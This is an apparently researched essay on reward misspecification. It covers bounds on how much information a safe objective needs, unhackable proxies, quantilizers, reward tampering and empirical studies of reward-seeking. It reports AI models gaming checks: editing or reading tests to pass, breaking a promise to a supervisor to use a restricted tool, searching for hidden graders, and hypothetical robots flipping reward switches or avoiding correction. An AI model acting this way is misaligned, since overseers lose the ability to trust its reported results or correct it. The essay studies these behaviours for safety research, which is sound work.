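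The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. If an outcome is the exact sequence of every request, log entry and sensor reading over several years, its attainability is tiny.

The safety threshold, V†, lies between two baselines. The higher one is the contemporary value, the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about r* or the environment. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, almost none of its code changes will be accepted. The lower baseline is the primordial value, the average result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to r*, which might mean rearranging the world into something nobody wants.

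An average result below V† counts as catastrophic. The grid agent could produce such a result if it were rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then edit the simulator so that the code still passes. This would create a serious risk of a blackout.

The theorem states that if the agent's average result is at least V†, then

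I(r*; r̃) ≥ D(V† ‖ b) / p

where p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D measures how different two biased coins are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x / y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x) / (1 − y))

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what the designer likes.

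### A favourite for every label

The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is either safe and worth 1, or unsafe and worth 0. Suppose each outcome has a one in 100 chance of being safe and a one in a million chance of being attainable, all independently, and each policy leads to one outcome with certainty. We can then give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, draw one label at random, and treat only the outcomes with that label as attainable.

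The agent takes the attainable outcome with the highest r̃. The designer doesn't know the winning label when she writes her message, so the outcome with the highest r̃ under each label (that label's favourite) must be good. Anyone who has r̃ and the labels can work out all million favourites, so by the data-processing inequality the favourites carry no more information about r* than r̃ does. Rewards under different labels are independent, so the total information in the favourites is at least the sum of what each carries about the rewards under its own label.

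A favourite chosen in ignorance of r* is safe with probability 0.01. To be safe with probability V, it has to carry at least D(V ‖ 0.01) bits. D curves upwards, so the cheapest way to reach a given average is to make all the favourites equally reliable. For a threshold of 0.5, each one needs

D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂ 0.505 = 2.33 bits

A million labels make 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes, about the size of two small photographs. (The general formula adds half the standard deviation to b to allow for outcomes with negative values. For these rewards it gives a weaker minimum of about 1.08 million bits.)

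### From megabytes to millions of terabytes

The minimum is inversely proportional to attainability but grows only slowly as b shrinks:

| Threshold V† | Baseline term b | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,329 bits (291 bytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits (0.29 MB) |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.51 million bits (0.69 MB) |
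| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.64 million bits (0.71 MB) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits (0.29 GB) |

If the first two inputs are 0.5 and 0.01, a 1,000-character program could meet the minimum only if some outcome had an attainability of at least about 1 in 3,400. A program that met the minimum could still be unsafe, because its bits could be about the wrong things.

For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure of perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of outcomes because each is so unlikely to be attainable.

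The number of outcomes in the plan is similar to 1/p in the table, so nearly all of the difference comes from D, which rises from 2.33 bits to terabytes. For D to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be so rare that b starts with almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

Safe futures may be rare, but a terabyte is what it takes to describe one future in full, down to the wording of its log entries. D depends on how many bits it takes to find *some* safe future. If safety fixed only one in every thousand bits of a one-terabyte description, D would be about half a gigabyte. A million outcomes would still need 500 terabytes, which is too much for any designer to write, but the example shows that the argument gives only a loose estimate of the total.

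### Outcomes that resemble each other

The independence assumption is not literally true, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version for the case mentioned earlier, where outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same reward. The formula is unchanged except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

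Whether this helps depends on whether the same environments allow the different outcomes. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one in a million environments. If the same environments allow all of them, the group's attainability is also one in a million, and the designer still needs 2.33 million bits. If the outcomes are attainable independently of each other, the agent can bring about at least one in 63% of environments, and the minimum drops to 3.7 bits.

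Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. They conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, based on the extreme case where similar outcomes are attainable together. That seems right for fine groups, such as futures that differ by one log entry, but less convincing for broad ones. Alice's robot can reach its target without touching lava on most maps, and if all the futures where it does so formed a single group with an attainability of 90%, the minimum would be 2.6 bits. But the agent would already have to know that Alice values everything in the group equally, which is itself information about what she wants.

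The model also leaves out an easy way to be safe. If r̃ gave every outcome 0, all policies would tie, and an agent that broke the tie by acting at random would get the contemporary value without any information about r*. In the theorem, however, the agent breaks ties by outcome, so even with a blank reward function it steers towards some arbitrary future.

The bound still applies to an agent that treats r̃ as evidence about r*, as in inverse reward design. Marklund and colleagues show that replacing r̃ with the average r* it implies can only help, but that the same minimum applies to the improved version. Being more cautious about outcomes can't raise the average further. The agent has to judge its actions as well as their outcomes, for example by imitating people or by doing nothing when in doubt.

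In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers reconsider the lower baseline. They call a definition based on an unrelated goal problematic because it is rarely obvious what an agent with such a goal would do in a particular environment. They instead use the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has a very simple description and nothing to do with r*. The upper baseline becomes the value when nobody deploys the agent. In their example, a 48-by-48 grid that people have been improving, the upper baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has lost about half the value people would have had without it.

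The change doesn't affect the worked example. All outcomes there have independent rewards from the same distribution, so any outcome chosen without knowledge of r* has the same average value, and the old and new lower baselines are the same. The baselines can differ in more realistic worlds, but the new paper gives only a definition, not a new count of bits.

### Does the designer have to supply all the bits?

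One reply to the theorem is that a language model already knows a lot about people, so it needs only the bits it lacks. If K is what the agent already knows and M is the designer's message,

I(r*; K, M) = I(r*; K) + I(r*; M | K)

The theorem sets a minimum for the total number of bits, but the designer has to supply only the bits the model doesn't already have. If the total is 2.33 million bits and the model already has 99% of them, she needs to send about 23,300 bits, or a page of text.

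This reply works better against the small estimate than the large one. The Oxford article's rough figure for GPT-4's storage was 30 trillion bits, or nearly 4 terabytes. Even if all of it were about human wishes, the large estimate of a million terabytes would be more than 250,000 times as much.

In Marklund and colleagues' later paper, the probabilities describe the designer's uncertainty rather than the agent's. She could write down her preferences given enough time, but before she starts she doesn't know which program would express them. She also chose the agent's initial beliefs, so they are part of what we are evaluating. On this view, a model's knowledge of people can reduce how much the designer has to write, but we can't assume that the knowledge is correct.

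The best evidence for the reply comes from other tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a program has to be to make a pretrained model good at a task. The program's length included any compressed training examples, prompt or adapter it contained, but not the model itself. Before adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

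The last few points required many more bits. Olmo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4%, roughly 275 times as many as it needed to score six points lower. A 3-billion-parameter model kept improving on the word problems up to 50 billion bits. After its developers trained it further, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, but that training had included similar problems. These figures are all upper limits, since shorter programs may achieve the same scores.

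The part of a safe objective that takes the most bits to specify may be the part that matters. A model that misjudges one outcome in five can still be useful if someone else picks the outcomes, but an agent that searches for the highest score tends to pick outcomes it overrates.

To support the reply, researchers would have to run a similar experiment on human wishes. They could measure how many bits of instructions or feedback a model needs before it can predict a person's judgements of unusual outcomes, including ones the person had not thought of beforehand. They should then let a strong optimiser search for outcomes that the model rates highly and ask the person to judge those. The agent would also have to act on the information it has, which the models in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests often failed to do.

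### One misjudged state

Pessimistic conclusions also follow in models without independent rewards. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of states, each with a human value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values match the human values on all but a share β of the states. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit always drives the human value to its minimum.

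In their example, an agent controls two railway switches:

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check whenever β allows at least one error. Only a check that requires the agent to be right about every state excludes all such proxies.

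States that people give the full value of 1 provide some protection. If 200 of 1,000 states have that value, a proxy has to underrate all 200 and overrate a terrible one to be catastrophic in this sense, which takes 201 errors. The theorem also shows only that a bad proxy *could* pass. Most single errors would not put the worst state at the top of the ranking.

### Proxies that can never mislead

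A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves out details but never favors a worse policy over a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise its average return while lowering the average true return. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

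Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and a proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but 0 for the kitchen. The proxy is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Any policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. But the proxy is hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both scales, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true scale, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher score.

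Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as r* does or ranks them all equally. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums both vary across policies and rank them differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

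With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of them behave differently, but it may not be much simpler than r*. For example, in a world with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 12 ways a reward function can rank them without ties. For each ranking, a proxy could safely rank only one pair of policies as equal.

So a proxy that is safe to improve in every possible way has to convey everything in r* that affects the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is arguably too strict. A proxy can fail it because of a tiny loss in true reward, or because it underrates excellent policies that the agent is unlikely to find, such as a way for a dishwashing robot to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may also work well in practice if the agent never finds the policies that the proxy misranks.

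### A little optimisation

An agent that optimises less is less likely to find those policies. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that starts from a set of harmless policies and shifts its choices towards higher proxy scores:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ × average r̃ under π)

P₀ spreads probability evenly over the policies that look best before the agent has any information. λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores r̃, and as λ grows, it approaches a perfect maximiser.

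Suppose almost half of a robot's routes are good, with a true value of 1, and almost half are poor, with a true value of 0, and r̃ scores all of these correctly. One route in 10,000 crosses lava. Its true value is −1, but r̃ gives it 3.

| λ | Chance of taking the lava route | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.25 |
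| 5 | 81% | −0.63 |

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that if the starting policies are not all equally good, then however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above 0 do better than the contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy equal to a multiple of r* plus random noise, where the multiple can be made small enough to satisfy any limit on information. As λ rises from 0, the true value at first rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance of the true values among the starting policies.

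The theorem doesn't identify the right λ, and the designer can't find it by watching the proxy. In the table, the average proxy score keeps rising from 0.5 to 2.6 while the true value rises and then collapses. With very few bits, the gain may also be tiny. The theorem's noise favours no outcome on average, whereas Alice tends to forget the same things.

Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a language model for moving away from its original version. In El Mansouri and colleagues' account, that penalty caused noisy rewards to do lasting harm, but here it protects against a bad proxy. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options. A robot that picked from the top tenth of the routes above would take the lava route once in 1,000 trips and average 0.998. This works because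 the misjudged route is rare even among the high-scoring routes.

Limits make a very capable agent less useful, because people want such agents for things they don't know how to do themselves, like curing cancer. An agent that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find a cure.

### Waiting to see what is possible

The theorem's minimum is so large because the designer has to prepare for every environment in advance. In the example with a million labels, only one label turns out to matter. If she could wait until the agent knew which outcomes were attainable, each choice would require at least 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million, or 6.64 bits to guarantee a safe outcome. Even if the agent just proposed attainable outcomes one at a time and she answered yes or no, it would find a safe one after 100 questions on average.

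This is the main attraction of learning preferences during deployment. Besides asking questions and receiving feedback, the agent can learn from its surroundings, because people have already shaped them to suit themselves. Some of the match between people's preferences and their surroundings has other causes. For example, Marklund and colleagues note in their later paper that people want oxygen and the air contains it because humans evolved on Earth.

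*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues for revisable objectives on different grounds. Human values conflict, so no consistent formal object can represent them completely, and a powerful system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification. If that is right, no message would be long enough. The paper criticizes only specifications that resist revision.

Asking later saves bits only if the designer can judge an outcome from its description and the agent waits for her answer before doing anything irreversible. A capable agent might propose a plan whose dangers she can't see, just as the grasp in the video looked real but wasn't. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe. Their theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it gives no minimum number of bits for an agent that keeps asking.

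## Do agents that know the exact reward function serve the designer or the score?

Alice can correct her program while the robot works only if the robot lets her. A robot that has read the program can treat the score of 0 for lava as evidence about what she wants, as in inverse reward design. Or it can maximise the score, in which case having read the program helps it find the shortcut across the lava sooner. A robot that maximises the score may also work out that it would gain more by altering the program or by keeping Alice from altering it.

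### Two switches and a diamond

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's interference with the process that produces its rewards. An agent that drives over lava because Alice's program has no penalty for it isn't tampering, since the program runs as she wrote it.

In their main example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Alice wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but her program has the signs the wrong way round. At every step it gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. She corrects it if the robot passes her. The grid also has two switches, one for each sign, which the robot can flip by standing on them. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Once everything is in place, each plan has these scores per step:

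| Plan | Reward the robot receives | Score by the original program | Score by r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make both signs positive, bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid Alice, bring the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass Alice, bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, so it picks the first plan. Everitt and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with a remedy, in which the agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the program it has now. If sₜ is the state at step t and θₜ is the program running at that step, the two objectives are

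received rewards: R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

current program: R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₁) + R(s₃; θ₁) + …

The robot gains nothing by flipping a switch, because that changes θ₂ and θ₃, which don't appear in the second sum. To compute that sum, the robot has to evaluate the program on situations that haven't happened, so it needs exact access to the program or a good estimate of it. Knowing the function therefore removes a reason to tamper with it in this case.

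The robot may still avoid Alice, depending on how it predicts its own behaviour. If it expects to obey the corrected program, it steers clear of her and collects rocks, because the correction would make it collect the diamond, which the current program scores at −1. A robot that plans as though it will always follow the current program has no reason to avoid her. If she is on its route, it walks past her, receives the correction and collects the diamond. This second robot is safe because it plans on a false assumption about itself, and it may waste effort carrying in rocks that it later has to carry out.

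Everitt and colleagues note that the better design depends on the danger. A robot that protects its program also guards it against accidental changes, while an indifferent robot lets Alice change it. Their proofs assume that the program affects the world only through the robot's choices. If that assumption fails, a robot might rewrite its program to convince others that it will cooperate. With either design, r̃ stays wrong unless someone corrects it.

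An agent can also falsify the program's input without changing the program. In another version of the grid, the robot can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to apply the program to the robot's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, because a robot that remembers putting up the pictures won't believe the diamonds are real. But the program then depends on how the robot encodes its beliefs. If further training changes the encoding, the same program can reward the opposite behaviour.

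### Answers the robot cannot steer

A robot that learns r* from Alice's answers could raise its score by influencing what she answers. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, what it concludes about the objective. For every candidate objective r,

average of P(r | what the agent observes) = the same value under every policy

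Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice minds it crossing the grass or doesn't. If it asks her and she always answers correctly, there is a 50% chance it becomes certain that she minds and a 50% chance it becomes certain that she doesn't, so its average belief stays at 50%. Now suppose she says "fine" to everything when she is in a hurry. A robot that knows this learns nothing by asking her then, so its belief also stays at 50%. But a robot that takes every answer at face value will always conclude that she doesn't mind, so it gains by asking when she is in a hurry, because it can then use the shortcut over the grass.

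Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The first treats r* as an unknown fact and Alice's answers as evidence about it, so the agent's only reason to affect her answers is to make them more informative. The second has the agent maximise the reward function that Alice *would* have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to her and waiting. In the grid with the switches, robots built either way collect the diamond.

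Both approaches have problems. An agent that seeks more informative answers might interrogate Alice forcefully. It must also assume something about how her answers depend on her wishes, and the usual assumption, that she is noisily rational, doesn't hold for answers the agent has manipulated. The approach based on a harmless policy avoids this difficulty, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction that Alice would not have made in the imagined world.

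### Does training produce an agent that seeks reward?

All these agents choose actions by their expected reward, but training an agent *with* rewards need not produce one that does so. Turner (2022) argues this for policy gradients in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The reward multiplies the training update after the agent has acted, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. If a designer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up, without requiring the robot to think about reward.

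Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't do both. Suppose the rubbish robot later discovers a button that delivers its rewards. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and it would eventually leave the rubbish on the floor. If the robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it can foresee this and stay away from the button.

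Turner argues that training can select for policies with high rewards without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Selection for reward also favours everything that goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selection favours seeking red objects just as strongly. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't refute this argument, because they assume enough exploration to find the high rewards. An agent may not seek out rewards it has never experienced, just as a person who has never tried a drug doesn't go to great lengths to get it, however rewarding it would be.

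In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano replies that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first strategy over time. Steve Byrnes responds that an agent might come to value the task early on, realise that further exploration could change its goals, and avoid the experiences that would do so. Lukas Finnveden finds this less convincing when the reward always differs slightly from any other sensible goal. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always score a little higher by predicting how the rater will respond.

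A small advantage in reward can be enough for one strategy to dominate. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a strategy by e raised to the power of its average reward. If predicting the rater earns 0.91 and doing the task earns 0.90, then 1,000 rounds shift the odds towards predicting the rater by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If both earn the same, the odds don't change. So in this model the agent's eventual goal depends on whether r̃ departs from r* during training, and on whether the agent can predict where. Byrnes points out that other forces, such as regularisation, could still favour the strategy that earns slightly less. *Physics of RL*, which studies when reward-seeking emerges, adds that a model can score highly with no concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation.

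The case for worry is stronger when an agent can observe its reward as it acts. The reward might help the agent judge its plans, but the agent could also form goals about the reward itself. Language models usually don't see their rewards during an episode, but they have read about graders and training before they receive their first reward, so a policy gradient can strengthen reasoning about graders from the start. Turner says he had not yet analysed the effects of pretraining.

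### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards exactly what the designer wants, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that serves the designer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developer prefers another, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

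grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate of the style when the developer likes it

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and about 0 for one that ignores both. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, taken during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap rose as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task:

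| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the two beliefs are equally common, one decision by the late snapshot reveals 0.50 bits about which belief it holds, compared with 0.02 bits for the early snapshot. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably lowered all four rates, but that can't explain why the gap between the columns grew.

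As a check, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. The paper still distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, because a model can learn the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without considering what the grader rewards, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably under a good grader.

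These results fit Christiano's prediction better than Turner's, though Turner never ruled out some concern for reward. They don't show why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these motives.

The models' written reasoning suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In a March 2026 article for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the same stage of o3's training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. General reasoning about grading and oversight also rose, in both ability and alignment tests. Later training, which included safety training, had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1%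 to 58.3% of runs. In a scenario about falsified records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the researchers' reading of the transcripts.

### Models that can see the tests

A coding agent that can open the tests that grade it has nearly exact access to r̃. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes frequent reward hacking in such settings in its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. It concluded that the models knew the cheating was not what users intended and cheated anyway. In a separate trial on real software tasks, an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* ran o3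 ten times on one task, speeding up a training script, and a second model that judged the transcripts found reward hacking in all ten runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks where r̃ and r* conflict. The researchers took ordinary tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The instructions told the model to follow the description, so every pass meant that it had put the tests first. The benchmark has 349 tasks in large code repositories and 103 short problems, each in both versions.

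Models could pass these tasks only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These rates show whether a model follows the designer's intent or the score when it can't satisfy both. They don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks left no honest way to pass.

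The researchers also varied how much access models had to the tests on the repository tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their honest performance. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but a model could still write code to fit the particular tests it had read. Access to the tests therefore helped models both work honestly and cheat, and so did feedback. Averaged over the models, allowing several attempts with reports on failed tests raised success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

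Later benchmarks used tasks that an honest agent could complete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a description and visible tests that checked each feature separately, then used hidden tests to check the features in combination. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it probably also includes honest mistakes, since an agent can get each feature right and still combine them badly.

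*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that contained natural shortcuts. The share of cases in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. Some models with rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution was harder to reach.

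Unclear descriptions also increase hacking. In *EvilGenie* (2025), every model tested hacked far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but the benchmark can't rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. When r̃ is precise and the description is vague, the tests may be the best evidence a model has about what the designer wants, so some apparent hacks could be reasonable guesses.

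An agent that doesn't know about a flaw has to find it before it can exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models had a memory of earlier games, and a flaw in the setup exposed the answer. Three of the five models exploited the flaw, often only after several wins and losses, and a model that had exploited it once was much more likely to do so again.

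Hiding the grader works less well if the agent looks for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that frontier coding models differed in whether, how often and how far they went beyond the task to look for answers or hidden tests. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

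### Telling the model that the score is not the goal

A designer who knows that r̃ is imperfect can say so. On *ImpossibleBench*, the loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a test that contradicted the description. In another experiment, the model could flag a faulty task for a person and end the attempt. These are the cheating rates on conflicting tasks:

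| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, repository tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, repository tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task, repository tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task, repository tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

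The option to flag a task helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. On the short problems, Zhong and colleagues' prompts reduced cheating and made no significant difference to success on the original tasks. But *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR tried several changes to its prompts and none helped much. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often hacked when told not to.

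Such instructions can have a different effect during training. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments it had used to train its production models. Researchers taught a model about flaws in the tests, through documents or in the prompt, then trained it with rewards. The model learned to exploit the flaws and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, including by attempting sabotage. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such results occur because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

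The Anthropic researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented the hacking as acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This method, called inoculation prompting, leaves r̃ unchanged but changes what the designer asks for in those episodes. Without the prompt, each rewarded hack reinforces doing something the model has reason to think its designers don't want. When hacking is allowed, the model has less reason to learn from these rewards that it should defy them.

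It isn't yet clear how general either result is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two sets of the Anthropic study's tests on their o3 snapshots and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful hacking had been rare in that part of o3's training, so the model had little to generalise from. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adapted the set-up for four smaller open models. In its version, a checker with loopholes supplies the reward, and a strict one, used only for auditing, shows how many of the passes are genuine.

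Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalisation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it, so a designer who tests the model only in familiar contexts might miss it.

Even a model that knows exactly how the score and the request differ may choose the score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gave o3 snapshots a simple request along with a stray note about grading that favoured the opposite answer. The late snapshot followed the note more often than the early one or the released model. It didn't do so when the note called the number a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward, so it wasn't just obeying the last thing it read. The late snapshot still sometimes followed the note when the prompt added that doing so would be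 misaligned and that the designers did not want it.
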